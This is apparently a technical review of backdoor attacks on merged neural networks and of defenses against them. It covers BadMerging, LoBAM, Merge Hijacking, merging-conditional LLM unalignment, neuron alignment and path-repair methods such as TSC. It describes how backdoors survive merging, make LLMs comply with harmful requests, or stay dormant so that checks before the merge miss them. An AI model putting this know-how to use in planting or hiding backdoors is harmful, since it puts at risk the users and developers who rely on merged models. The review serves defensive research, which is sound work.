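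Neither half of the method is enough by itself. The fitted patch alone worked 96.4% of the time on a merge of the five partners, none of which had learned CIFAR-100. When the merge also included a clean CIFAR-100 model, the patch worked only 18.2% of the time, and it hardly ever worked on the clean model alone. Learning the attacked task properly seems to repair the weakness that the patch exploits. The planted backdoor prevents this repair in the attacker's own model but not in the partners.

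This probably explains why BadMerging did so much worse in Pawlak and colleagues' experiments when the partners had also learned CIFAR-100. But when Zhang and colleagues tested partners with the same task, BadMerging stayed above 90% as they added models, while ordinary attacks quickly dropped to zero. They used plain averaging, so λ fell with each added model. They had also changed the attack for this case by fitting the patch to a clean model that had already learned the task, whereas Pawlak and colleagues describe fitting it to the pretrained model. If that explains the different results, the attack's survival depends on how well the attacker guesses what the partners will have learned.

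Under task arithmetic, adding models trained on other tasks lowered attack success only slightly, from 100% in a merge of two models to 92.5% in a merge of eight. The backdoored model's coefficient was 0.3 in both merges, so the decline reflects interference from the other models, and the comparison does not test dilution.

The attacker can also target a task that only a partner supplied. In one case, the attacker uploaded a CIFAR-100 model, and the merged model then mistook other traffic signs for stop signs 92.9% to 99.1% of the time. The attacker needed a few pictures of the target class but no other knowledge of the partner's task. These attacks were weaker on a larger CLIP model, where one aimed at a class of car succeeded 79.0% to 88.4% of the time.

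Zhang and colleagues then tried four existing defences, and none of them stopped the attack:

- Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct a trigger for each class and looks for a class whose trigger is abnormal. It flags a model that scores above 2. The backdoored models scored between 0.89 and 1.78, much like the clean ones.
- MM-BD looks for a class that the model can favour by an unusually large margin. It flags p-values below 0.05, and the backdoored models had p-values of 0.34 or more.
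- Fine-Pruning removes neurons that matter little on clean data. By the time it had pushed accuracy below 50%, attack success had fallen by about 11 percentage points in the merged CIFAR-100 model and by one point or less in the other cases.
- Scale-up tries to filter out triggered pictures as they arrive. With a threshold that rejected 10% of clean pictures, it missed 43.5% of triggered ones on average.

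Scale-up caught more than half of the triggered pictures, but few users would accept losing a tenth of their ordinary inputs for that. No part of the attack is designed to evade any of the four, so an attacker who also planned for them might do even better.

### Enlarging the backdoor

*LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who lacks the computing power to fully fine-tune a large model and instead uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small correction to them. BadMerging's success rate fell from 98.6% with full fine-tuning to between 46.8% and 58.6% with LoRA.

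They attribute the drop to how little LoRA changes the model. The malicious model was a distance of 129 from the base model in weight space after full fine-tuning, but only 4 to 8 after LoRA. Perhaps more surprisingly, the attack still worked about half the time with a change at least 16 times smaller. This fits the idea that much of BadMerging's strength comes from the base model's own weakness to the patch.

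LoBAM makes up for the small change by enlarging the part of the weights that carries the backdoor before the attacker uploads the model. Yin and colleagues report attack success rates above 98% when the attacker's CIFAR-100 model was merged with five clean models, whether the attack targeted CIFAR-100 or another merged model's task. The best competing attack reached at most 57%.

The enlarged part can also visibly damage the model that the attacker uploads. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied LoBAM to the language model Llama-3-8B. A moderate enlargement gave at most 0.4% attack success after merging. A stronger one gave 100%, but their figures imply that the uploaded model then scored zero on its intended task, so anyone who tested it before merging would have rejected it. LoBAM was designed for image models, and a version tuned for language models might avoid this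 problem.

Yuan and colleagues' own attack also enlarges the backdoor, but then restores the model's accuracy on its task. They merged three versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained to recognise paraphrases, one to match questions with answers and one to detect hate speech. The attacker had supplied only the paraphrase model. When the input contained the trigger, a rare word, the merged model gave the attacker's fixed reply 91.8% to 100% of the time across all three tasks and four merging methods. Its accuracy was at most 3.4 points below that of a clean merge. The success rate of an ordinary BadNets backdoor fell from 100% to zero in the same merges. Yuan and colleagues' attack also withstood paraphrasing of the inputs, a filter on the generated text called CleanGen, and Fine-Pruning.

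A fixed reply is an easy goal for a backdoor, because the model has to produce the same word whatever the question. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Unalignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) adapted Merge Hijacking so that the trigger would make a model comply with harmful requests. In merges of two models, this version succeeded 72.5% to 93.3% of the time. When another model was added, success fell to 6.7% or less under two of the three merging methods but stayed at 91.7% under TIES. The added model's own training probably counteracted the backdoor where success fell. A smaller share for the attacker's model cannot explain the drop, because the coefficient was 1 throughout.

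### Models that become harmful when merged

All the attacks above start with a model that already contains a working backdoor. Chen and colleagues also built a model that refused every harmful request in their tests, with or without the trigger. After they merged it with one or two clean models from the same base, the trigger made the merged model comply between 85.8% and 95.8% of the time, across three model families and three merging methods.

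Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, altered two models so that their merge complied with 71.9% to 85.4% of harmful requests without any trigger, compared with 1.9% to 24.0% when the unaltered models were merged. The attacker must control both models, and the altered models already complied with some harmful requests before merging. One based on Llama 3 complied with 23.3%, up from 1.0%.

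These results undermine the belief that averaging can only help. The dilution argument implies that attack success is highest in the suspect model itself. A defender who accepts this might average a model with a couple of others as a precaution, on the grounds that the worst outcome is a wasted effort. Chen and colleagues tested their attack against plain averaging, and also against merges that added every task vector at full strength:

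| Models merged | Plain averaging (λ = 1/n) | Full strength (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 91.7% | 95.8% |
| 3 | 87.5% | 95.0% |
| 4 | 16.7% | 95.0% |
| 5 | 4.2% | 95.0% |
| 6 | 0% | 95.0% |
| 7 | 0% | 93.3% |

The attack success rate was zero for the suspect model alone, so averaging it with one or two partners was far worse than leaving it unmerged. The dilution argument still holds when the backdoor's share of the average is small, since the backdoor had almost gone by the fifth model. It fails when the share is large, because attack success does not have to rise steadily with that share. Testing the suspect model before the merge would not have helped, because it had no working backdoor at that point.

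The last column shows that adding models to the merge dilutes a backdoor only if the backdoor's coefficient shrinks as more models join. When the coefficient stayed at full strength, the extra models gave no protection and eventually made the merged model less safe. The merge of seven models complied with 92.5% of harmful requests even without the trigger, although none of the seven had complied with more than about 4% by itself.

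### What defenders can do about it

Adding more partner models is the simplest defense, provided that the defender really averages them. Averaging six models was enough to stop Chen and colleagues' attack. They had designed it to work with unknown partners and merging methods but had not tuned it for small coefficients, and they suggest that a stronger backdoor could survive these better. Adding partners was not enough against BadMerging when the attacker had fitted the patch to the task the partners shared.

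Pawlak and colleagues base a defence on the overlap between different backdoors. The defender makes a white-square backdoor and subtracts a multiple of its backdoor vector (β in the earlier formulas) from the merged model. The defender can do this without knowing the attacker's data, trigger or target class.

The subtraction relies on similarity between attacks, and the backdoor vectors of BadMerging and the white square did have cosine similarities between 0.50 and 0.67 on three datasets. The subtraction has been only a modest defence so far, since BadMerging still worked two times out of three afterwards on the ImageNet subset. BadMerging also predates the defence, so its designers could not have prepared for it. An attacker who expected the subtraction would have reason to look for a backdoor that resembles the white square's as little as possible.

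In the same paper, Pawlak and colleagues built a stronger attack by combining several backdoor vectors into one. With this attack, even the plain white-square backdoor survived merging. The white square does not exploit a weakness of the base model, so repairing such weaknesses would not be a complete defence.

Zhu and colleagues object that subtraction in weight space tends to damage the model's ordinary skills, because the same weights serve both the backdoor and the clean task. Their alternative, Linear Feature Path Minimization, trains an extra model as an antidote and merges it in:

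W′ = W_base + (1−α)·(merged task vector) + α·(antidote's task vector)

The factor 1−α dilutes the backdoor a little, but most of the protection is supposed to come from the antidote. The defender cannot train the antidote on triggered inputs because the trigger is unknown. Instead, the defender uses a small dataset to search for disturbances to the merged model's internal features that change its answers as a trigger would, while preserving the features that represent the picture's real content. The defender then trains the antidote to give the right answers despite these disturbances.

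The merge of the antidote with the suspect model must resist them too. Zhu and colleagues therefore train for robustness along the whole line between the two models, so whoever merges the models can choose α after training. They work with features because merging models from the same base roughly averages their features.

They tested the method on BadMerging and LoBAM, with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and report that it consistently suppressed the backdoors along the line. Both attacks date from 2024, so neither was designed in response to this defence. BadMerging may also be an easy case for the method, because its trigger exploits a natural weakness of the base model and the antidote trains against similar disturbances. A backdoor unrelated to any natural weakness could be harder to imitate without the trigger. The method also needs data and training, so it loses the convenience that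 made averaging attractive.

Defending against merging-conditional attacks requires checking the merged model as well as its parts. Chen and colleagues tested BEAT, a detector meant to distinguish triggered requests from ordinary harmful ones. On the attacker's model alone, its AUROC was between 50% and 57%, where 50% is chance. After the merge, it was between 94% and 100%. A second detector, ConfGuard, found nothing before the merge and had F1 scores between 78% and 87% afterwards. The attack's designers assumed that somebody would inspect the model before merging, but they did not try to hide the backdoor once merging had activated it.

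The success of repair also depended on its timing. In tests with Qwen-3.5-9B, a short round of fine-tuning on safe replies after the merge cut attack success from about 95% to 25% or less. The same fine-tuning before the merge activated the backdoor, and the attacker's model then complied with 95.8% of triggered requests without any merging. Not every kind of fine-tuning does this. After a gentler round on general instructions, a Llama version of the model complied with only 0.8% of triggered requests. Activation by fine-tuning is still a risk for path repair, because a defender who has only one model gets the second endpoint by fine-tuning a copy of it.

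## Why the networks must match in architecture and neuron order

Nearly all the merges described so far combined models fine-tuned from one base model. Without any effort by the defender, such models usually have weights of the same shapes, outputs with the same meanings, and neurons that serve similar functions at matching positions. When the models being merged don't meet these conditions, averaging may remove a backdoor only because it has broken the network.

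### Equal shapes and equal outputs

Arora and colleagues list two of these conditions among the limitations of their defence. Every partner must have the same base architecture as the suspect model and produce the same kind of output. BERT-base and RoBERTa-large are similar in design, but RoBERTa-large has more and wider layers, so many of its weights have no counterpart in BERT-base.

Two models can have weights of the same shape but assign different meanings to their outputs. Suppose two sentiment classifiers each have two output neurons, and the first neuron stands for "negative" in one model and "positive" in the other. Averaging their last layers would cancel much of what both had learned. A defender who notices can fix this by swapping two rows of weights, but different vocabularies are harder to reconcile. A language model stores one row of weights for each word or word fragment. If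 row 500 stands for "river" in one model and "tax" in another, averaging produces a row that represents neither word.

Outputs need not match as closely when the models have a general-purpose output. BadMerging could combine CLIP models for different tasks because CLIP has no fixed list of output neurons. Such models are compatible, but merging them may do little to weaken a backdoor, as in Pawlak and colleagues' tests.

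Some suspect models have no suitable partner. Arora and colleagues found eight public sentiment classifiers built on the same BERT model, but a hospital that bought a custom network for an unusual kind of scan would probably find none. Path repair requires the same match in shapes and outputs, but a defender can always meet this requirement by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect model.

### Two working networks with a useless average

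Matching shapes and outputs are still not enough, because the order of the neurons within a layer is arbitrary. Consider a network with one input x, two hidden neurons and one output. Each hidden neuron multiplies x by its weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or zero otherwise (an operation called ReLU). With hidden weights (1, −1) and output weights (2, −1), the network computes:

f(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

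Swapping the two neurons, along with their output weights, gives hidden weights (−1, 1) and output weights (−1, 2). The formula has the same two terms in the other order, so the network computes the same function.

Now suppose this function contains a backdoor. Ordinary inputs lie between −5 and 5, the trigger adds 20 to the input, and the attack succeeds if the output exceeds 20.

| Network | Hidden weights | Output weights | Output for x = 3 | Output for x = −3 | Output for x = 3 with the trigger |
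|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −1) | (2, −1) | 6 | −3 | 46 |
| Reordered | (−1, 1) | (−1, 2) | 6 | −3 | 46 |
| Average | (0, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the original and reordered networks, ordinary inputs never produce more than 10 and triggered inputs always produce at least 30, so the attack succeeds 100% of the time. The averaged network outputs zero for every input, so attack success falls to 0%. Under the dilution argument, the backdoor should have survived intact because both networks had it. The averaged network has also lost everything else the two networks could do.

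A broken classifier may give almost the same answer to every input. Its attack success is then close to 100% if that answer is the attacker's target, and close to 0% otherwise. With ten classes, an arbitrary constant answer would look like a successful repair nine times out of ten if judged by attack success alone. A defender can detect this failure by measuring clean accuracy, which doesn't require knowing the trigger. Partial damage is harder to interpret. If clean accuracy falls from 95% to 66% and attack success also falls, the damage probably caused some of the fall in attack success.

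### Putting the neurons in the same order

The same swap works in any layer of a larger network. Let W_l be the weights of layer l, b_l its biases, and P_l a permutation matrix, which reorders the layer's neurons. The network computes the same function after this change to every layer:

W_l → P_l W_l P_{l−1}ᵀ and b_l → P_l b_l

P_l puts the neurons of layer l in their new order, and P_{l−1}ᵀ rearranges their incoming weights to match the new order of layer l−1. The network's inputs and final outputs stay in their original order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) estimates that a ResNet50 has about 10⁵⁵¹⁰⁹ equivalent arrangements, so the neuron orders of two networks trained from different random starts will almost never match by chance. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason that averaging such networks usually fails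 catastrophically, even when both are accurate.

Researchers measure the damage by the loss barrier, which is the largest rise in loss along the straight line between two networks θ₁ and θ₂:

B(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [ L((1−α)θ₁ + αθ₂) − (1−α)L(θ₁) − αL(θ₂) ]

*The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) reports barriers of about 0.90 on CIFAR-10 and 0.99 on CIFAR-100 for both VGG-16 and ResNet-18, roughly the error rates of random guessing among ten and a hundred classes. A network with one hidden layer had a barrier of only 0.02 on handwritten digits but 0.49 on CIFAR-10. Barriers generally grew with depth, and in shallow networks they became small once the layers were very wide.

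Entezari and colleagues conjectured that, if networks are wide enough, the neurons in most solutions found by ordinary training can be reordered so that no barrier remains between any two of those solutions. They proved this only for networks with one hidden layer, at random initialisation. Their evidence for trained networks was indirect. Across more than 3,000 of them, barriers between separately trained networks resembled those between randomly reordered copies of a single network. If the conjecture holds, a defender could use most separately trained networks of the same architecture as partners after finding the right neuron order.

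One way to find the matching neuron order is to compare activations. The defender runs the same clean examples through both networks, records how strongly each neuron responds, and computes the correlation between every pair of neurons from the same layer of the two networks. The Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation. In the two-neuron example, each neuron correlates perfectly with its counterpart in the other position. The algorithm swaps them back, so averaging gives the original network.

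Ainsworth and colleagues also matched neurons by their weights alone, which takes seconds and needs no data. Finding the best match for a deep network is intractable, so their method improves the match one layer at a time while holding the other layers fixed. It produced the first straight line without a barrier between separately trained ResNets on CIFAR-10, although the networks had to be unusually wide. On ImageNet, their matching methods reduced the barrier by 67%.

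*REPAIR* (Jordan, Sedghi and colleagues, 2022) identifies a reason why reordering often falls short. Even after matching, paired neurons typically have a correlation of only about 0.4. Averaging two signals with equal variance and correlation ρ multiplies the variance by (1 + ρ)/2, which is 0.7 here. The loss appears to compound from layer to layer, and by the last layers of merged VGG and ResNet50 networks the variance had shrunk more than tenfold. Neurons whose activations hardly vary cannot distinguish one input from another. The paper's remedy, also called REPAIR, rescales each neuron of the merged network so that its mean and spread match the average of the two originals. It needs about 5,000 training examples.

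| Networks (accuracy at the midpoint) | Reordered | Reordered and rescaled |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 66.0% | 94.1% |
| ResNet50, ImageNet | below 1% | 56.5% |
| Wide ResNet20 with BatchNorm, CIFAR-10 | 32.3% | 94.4% |
| Wide ResNet20 with LayerNorm, CIFAR-10 | 90.3% | 93.2% |

The ResNet18 result is close to the original networks' 95.5%, while the ResNet50 result is still about 20 points short. As the last two rows show, Ainsworth and colleagues did so well without rescaling because their ResNets used LayerNorm, which renormalises the signals for each new input. The more common BatchNorm applies fixed factors after training.

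Rescaling may make a backdoor more effective. Shrunken activations probably weaken a network's response to a trigger as well as to ordinary inputs, and REPAIR restores their strength. Attack success could therefore be low before rescaling and higher afterwards. The later figure is the relevant one because nobody would want to use the network without rescaling.

Averaging more than two separately trained networks is harder, because a neuron order that works for one pair may not work for the others. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) argues that existing evidence covers only pairs. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) works around this by merging models in pairs, then merging the results in pairs, so eight models take three rounds. Each model still contributes one eighth, as in a plain average. Reordering can also help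 path repair, since Entezari and colleagues cite earlier work in which it made low-loss curves easier to find.

### Aligning transformers

Most of the models that people merge today are transformers, whose weights have more freedom than a change of order. An attention head, the part of a transformer that decides which words to relate to each other, computes its scores from the product of a query matrix W_Q and a key matrix W_K. For any invertible matrix M, replacing W_Q with W_Q M and W_K with W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ leaves that product unchanged:

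(W_Q M)(W_K(M⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ = W_Q M M⁻¹ W_Kᵀ = W_Q W_Kᵀ

Two attention heads can compute the same attention scores with weights that look unrelated, because infinitely many pairs of query and key matrices produce the same scores. *Training-Free Transformer Merging via Sequential Local Operator Alignment* (2026) points out that averaging the query and key matrices separately can break a computation that depends on both, and its method merges the combined operations instead.

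Li and Shen (2026), in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, tested several alignment methods on separately trained public transformers. ViT models classify ImageNet images, and Pythia models predict text. The table gives the loss barrier between two models of each kind.

| Method | ViT-Base | ViT-Large | Pythia-160M | Pythia-1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
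| No alignment | 6.57 | 6.47 | 6.28 | 4.60 |
| Weight matching | 6.50 | 6.48 | 6.04 | 4.75 |
| Learned matching | 2.00 | 1.23 | 0.39 | 0.42 |
| Dual learned matching | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Weight matching, which had worked on wide ResNets, hardly helps here and slightly raises two of the four barriers. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) introduces learned matching, which adjusts one model's weights by gradient descent to lower the loss of the blended models, using only changes that preserve what the model computes. Li and Shen's dual version adjusts both models, and with it ViT-Large kept more than 69% accuracy at every point on the line between them. The method worked less well on the language model OLMo-7B, which had a much higher barrier than a Pythia model of similar size.

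A defender who used these methods would need data and training, so averaging would lose most of its convenience. The methods also require compatible architectures, dimensions and vocabularies. Li and Shen say that merging different architectures remains a challenge, so defending a suspect model that has no matching public model seems little easier than it was in 2024, when Arora and colleagues stated their limitations.

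### Compatible partners and independent partners

Models fine-tuned from the same base generally avoid these problems. Each neuron starts with the same role in every copy, and fine-tuning usually changes the weights too little to change those roles. Loss therefore usually stays low along the straight line between the models' weights, as Entezari and colleagues note, although Ainsworth and colleagues mention fine-tuned models that still had a loss barrier between them.

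The models that are easiest to average are therefore the most likely to share a poisoned base model. All eight Hugging Face classifiers in Arora and colleagues' test came from the same model, bert-base-uncased, so a backdoor in that model could have reached all of them.

Averaging with models whose bases were trained separately could dilute a backdoor in the base model. To reduce the backdoored model's share of the average to one sixth, the defender would need five other models of the same architecture, each with its own clean base, and would have to align the neurons across all of them. Few large models are likely to have that many public counterparts with the same architecture. Even separately trained bases may share a backdoor, because their developers may have used the same poisoned web pages.

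Partner networks trained on different data would be safer, and alignment still works to some extent in that case. Jordan and colleagues split CIFAR-100 between two networks so that each saw mostly one half of the classes. After reordering and rescaling, many of the blended networks had a clearly lower loss on the full test set than either original.

An attacker could also make a plain average fail by reordering the neurons of a poisoned BERT classifier before uploading it. Users would notice no difference, but when the defender averaged the classifier with others fine-tuned from the same base model, clean accuracy would collapse, and the defender might give up on merging. Matching the suspect's weights to those of the public base model should undo a simple reordering, because fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly.

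### Whether alignment also lines up the backdoor

Suppose a defender aligns the neurons of two separately trained networks that happen to have the same backdoor. If the alignment also pairs up the neurons that detect the trigger, the averaged network will keep the backdoor along with the ordinary skills.

Activation matching on clean data may not pair the two networks' trigger neurons. A neuron that responds only to the trigger is almost inactive on clean examples, so its correlations with other neurons are mostly noise. The algorithm must still pair it with a neuron in the other network, probably one that also rarely responds. If each network has ten rarely active neurons, one of which is the trigger neuron, the chance that the two trigger neurons are paired is about one in ten. Otherwise, the averaged network contains both trigger neurons, with their incoming and outgoing weights halved.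 Each then has about a quarter of its original effect, so together they have about half.

Weight matching offers less protection, because two neurons that detect the same white block may well have similar incoming weights. If a backdoor relies on the same neurons as the ordinary task, either method would tend to align the backdoor across the networks.

Peng and colleagues prove, under certain assumptions, that aligning two networks lowers an upper bound on the loss along a trained curve between them. The proof applies only to the data on which the alignment brought the networks' features closer together, so aligning them on clean images gives no guarantee about the loss on triggered images.

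Peng and colleagues come closest to testing this in the same paper. Their defence begins by deliberately misaligning two copies of the backdoored network and yields an intermediate network with a higher loss on both triggered and clean images. They then use clean data to reorder this network's neurons to match the backdoored network, and train a second curve between the two. In a CIFAR-10 example, the loss on triggered images rose gradually along that curve with distance from the backdoored network, while some points on the curve had a lower clean loss than the intermediate network.

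So alignment on clean data helped recover the ordinary skill without fully restoring the backdoor. This is weak evidence about averaging, because the intermediate network had already lost much of the backdoor and the training on clean images also shaped the curve. A direct test would take two separately trained networks with the same backdoor, align them once on clean data and once on triggered data, and compare attack success in the two averaged networks after rescaling. The main alignment experiments, from *Git Re-Basin* to Li and Shen's, measured performance only on ordinary data.

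## Why the two ends of the path must lie in different regions

A defender with only one suspect network can still use path repair by taking a fine-tuned copy as the second endpoint. Zhao and colleagues reported that this worked, but Peng and colleagues later tested path repair against a wider range of attacks and found that most of the backdoors survived almost intact. They attributed this to the two endpoints being too close together.

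### Path repair with one model

Zhao and colleagues tested the one-model version on a backdoored VGG network for CIFAR-10. They fine-tuned a copy on 2,000 clean images for 100 epochs and then trained a curve from the original to the copy. When they used 250 images to train the curve, the trigger failed completely at t = 0.25.

However, the fine-tuned copy was already free of the backdoor before they trained the curve. It also had higher clean accuracy than the network at t = 0.25, so a defender would have done better to keep the copy. The experiment shows that the backdoor disappears early on such a path. A defender would need a path when fine-tuning has left the backdoor in place, but the experiment does not show whether a path can remove it in that case.

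The formula for the curve shows what the path adds. Let d be the change that fine-tuning made, so that the second endpoint is w₁ + d, and let δ again be the distance that training moved the bend from the midpoint. Then:

φ(t) = w₁ + t·d + 2t(1−t)δ

φ(0.25) = w₁ + 0.25d + 0.375δ

If δ is small, the network at t = 0.25 is the suspect network with a quarter of the fine-tuning applied. It should be harder to clean than the fine-tuned endpoint, for the same reason that a backdoor often still works after averaging halves it.

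Zhao and colleagues also recommend the one-model version to a defender whose two models are nearly identical. If the endpoints are identical, d is zero and every point on the curve is the suspect network plus at most half of δ, so training the path is just an indirect way of fine-tuning. Replacing one endpoint with a fine-tuned copy separates the two by an amount that depends on how hard the defender fine-tunes.

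### Loss basins for clean and triggered data

Two networks share a loss basin if the loss does not rise along the straight line between their weights. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai, in *Linear Mode Connectivity between Multiple Models modulo Permutation Symmetries*, describe evidence that the basin reached by ordinary training is roughly convex, and it has an equivalent copy for each ordering of the neurons.

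Whether two networks share a basin depends on the data used to measure the loss. For a backdoored network, the clean loss is measured on ordinary inputs. The triggered loss is measured on triggered inputs, with the attacker's target as the correct answer, so it is low when the attack works.

A lightly fine-tuned copy of a backdoored network probably shares a basin with the original for both clean and triggered data. If the defender fine-tunes until the backdoor is gone, the copy may still share the original's basin for clean data, but its loss on triggered data is now high. The attack must therefore stop working somewhere on the line between the two networks. A defender without the trigger can measure only the clean loss, so they cannot tell these two cases apart.

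### Why clean training may leave the curve where it is

Peng and colleagues' objection concerns a copy that still has the backdoor. The curve starts out as a straight line between the endpoints. If the endpoints share a basin for clean data, the clean loss is already low along that line, so the clean gradient hardly moves the bend, δ stays small, and the trained curve stays close to the line. If the endpoints also share a basin for triggered data, the attack works at every point on the curve.

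If the two networks were trained separately, by contrast, the clean loss is high in the middle of the line between them, so the bend has to move a long way and can reach networks that no longer have the backdoor.

Peng and colleagues plotted the losses for one ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the images poisoned by SSBA, an attack whose invisible trigger differs from image to image. When they joined the network to a slightly fine-tuned copy of itself, the loss on images with the trigger stayed low along the curve.

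They then measured attack success for many attacks. The defender had 5% of the clean training data, trained the curve for 200 epochs and kept the network at t = 0.4. These are the results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 at a poisoning rate of 5%:

| Attack | Trigger | Before repair | After path repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | White square in a corner | 88.7% | 7.6% |
| WaNet | Barely visible warping | 85.5% | 20.8% |
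| Narcissus | Optimised pattern | 90.9% | 86.6% |
| SSBA | Invisible, differs by image | 94.9% | 92.1% |
| Input-aware | Generated for each image | 90.2% | 95.5% |
| SIG | Wave pattern | 95.1% | 95.8% |
| LF | Pattern designed by frequency analysis | 98.0% | 97.3% |
| Blended | Faint cartoon over the whole image | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| LC | Chequered patches in all four corners | 98.3% | 99.9% |

Path repair clearly worked against BadNet, the kind of trigger Zhao and colleagues used, and mostly worked against WaNet. It did almost nothing against the other seven attacks, three of which succeeded slightly more often afterwards. On ImageNet100, a hundred-class set of larger photographs, even BadNet still succeeded 99.7% of the time after path repair of a ResNet50, at a poisoning rate of only 0.5%.

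### Mixed results on image encoders

An image encoder turns a picture into a list of features, which other people use for their own tasks. Peng and colleagues tested encoders trained with SimCLR, a method that needs no labels because it teaches the encoder to give similar features to two altered versions of the same picture. The attack, BadEncoder, makes the encoder give pictures containing the trigger the features of a class the attacker chose. To measure the attack's success, they trained a simple classifier on the encoder's features for each of three tasks: recognising objects (STL10), traffic signs (GTSRB) and house numbers (SVHN).

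Attack success was above 98% in every case before repair. After path repair, with t = 0.25, it was:

| Encoder trained on | Objects | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.9% | 0.5% | 65.6% |
| ImageNet | 2.1% | 0.1% | 34.2% |

It is unclear why the attacks on house numbers survived. The attacker had prepared a separate encoder for each task, so the backdoors may have differed in strength. Unfamiliar pictures seem a less likely reason. The clean images for the repair came from CIFAR-10 or ImageNet100, and path repair worked best on traffic signs even though CIFAR-10 contains neither traffic signs nor house numbers.

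Path repair also only partly weakened CTRL, an attack that uses an invisible frequency trigger against encoders. On CIFAR-10, the attack's success rate fell from 93.8% to 44.6%.

Path repair did not remove the BadEncoder backdoor from CLIP. The attack still succeeded between 96.6% and 99.9% of the time across five datasets, whether Peng and colleagues trained a classifier on the features or used CLIP directly. They had trained each curve for only two epochs, on about 120,000 captioned pictures in batches of 32,768. The bend was therefore updated fewer than 40 times, even if each picture's five captions count separately. The brief training may have contributed to the failure, although their own method removed the backdoor with curves trained just as briefly.

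### Why the two papers disagree

The type of trigger explains part of the difference. Peng and colleagues put a white square in the corner of 10% of the images, almost the same attack as in the 2020 experiments. Path repair of a ResNet18 then left an attack success rate of 2.0%, close to the 1.1% that Zhao and colleagues had reported for VGG. At poisoning rates of 5% and 1%, it left 7.6% and 18.1%.

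But a corner patch can be hard to remove. Path repair left BadNet at 55.2% on VGG19-BN and 70.2% on Inception-v3, two other image classifiers. BadEncoder's trigger is also a white square in the corner, and it survived on CLIP. The ranking of attacks also changed with the architecture. LF, which had barely weakened on ResNet18, fell to 1.0% on VGG19-BN.

The choice of t does not explain the failures. Peng and colleagues kept the classifier at t = 0.4, which is further from the suspect network than the t = 0.25 that Zhao and colleagues used in their one-model experiment. The greater distance should have made removal easier.

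The strength of the fine-tuning probably matters more. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned their copy for 100 epochs, long enough to remove the backdoor. Peng and colleagues give detailed settings for the curve but describe the second endpoint only as slightly fine-tuned. In their own method, slight fine-tuning means 5 epochs at a learning rate of 0.0001. If they prepared the endpoint for path repair in a similar way, it must have been very close to the suspect network.

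Zhao and colleagues found that fine-tuning is sensitive to settings such as the learning rate. When they fine-tuned on 1,000 clean images with a learning rate of 0.01, the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. A rate of 0.05 removed the backdoor faster but could reduce clean accuracy more. A defender who cannot measure attack success cannot easily tell which setting is strong enough to remove the backdoor.

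Peng and colleagues also tested a defence with stronger fine-tuning. In their version of Fine-Pruning, the defender removes a few neurons and then fine-tunes the network for 100 epochs at a learning rate of 0.01. With the same clean data, attack success was lower than with path repair for all nine attacks in the ResNet18 table. It fell to 1.2% for BadNet and 16.3% for SSBA, but remained at 49.5% for Blended and 59.1% for LF. So a more strongly fine-tuned endpoint would probably have improved path repair, though perhaps not enough to make it reliable.

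The two studies also used different clean images. Zhao and colleagues took the images for their paths from the test set, which the networks had never seen, and their two backdoored VGG networks misclassified about one new image in seven. Peng and colleagues used images from the training set. The suspect networks had presumably learned most of these already, so there was less loss for the curve to reduce.

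Peng and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation well, although they do not discuss the pattern. Seven of their backdoored networks had clean accuracy below 90% before repair, and path repair lowered attack success to between 1.0% and 12.8% in all seven. The other eleven networks with the VGG19-BN and Inception-v3 designs were more accurate before repair, and attack success stayed between 22.2% and 100% afterward.

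The LC and SIG attacks come close to a controlled test of the idea. Both put the trigger only on pictures that already belong to the target class, "airplane". Each class makes up a tenth of CIFAR-10, so at a poisoning rate of 10% every airplane in the training set had the trigger. The resulting ResNet18 networks were about nine percentage points less accurate than those trained at a 5% rate, presumably because they had never learned to recognise airplanes without the trigger.

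These networks could therefore still learn from the defender's clean images. Path repair reduced the success rate of LC to 12.8% and of SIG to 1.3%, whereas both had stayed above 95% at the 5% poisoning rate. Both attacks were easier to remove when they used more poisoned data, because training on the clean images then moved the curve.

Path repair can still fail to remove a backdoor even when the networks have room to improve on clean data. On ImageNet100, path repair raised the clean accuracy of the two networks with the Input-aware backdoor by about six or seven points, but the attack still succeeded 51.5% and 68.6% of the time.

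A defender who doesn't know the trigger can still partly check whether both endpoints lie in the same region. If the clean loss halfway along the straight line between them is no higher than at the ends, training the curve will probably change little. Any removal then has to come from the fine-tuning, so the defender might as well keep the fine-tuned copy.

### Moving the copy to another basin

Peng and colleagues' remedy, Two-stage Symmetry Connectivity (TSC), creates a distant endpoint from the suspect network alone. It reorders the neurons of a copy, which keeps the same accuracy and the same backdoor but moves to a different basin. For classifiers, the procedure is:

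1. Pair the copy's neurons with the original's by their activations on clean images, as in ordinary alignment, but choose the order with the lowest total correlation instead of the highest.
2. Train a curve between the suspect network and the reordered copy on clean data for 200 epochs.
3. Take the network at t = 0.4 on this curve. At this point both the backdoor and the ordinary skill have usually suffered.
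4. Reorder that network's neurons to match the suspect network again, using clean data.
5. Train a second curve between the suspect network and the realigned one, again for 200 epochs, and take the network at t = 0.4.
6. Fine-tune the result lightly for 5 epochs and use it as the suspect network in the next round. Stop after three rounds.

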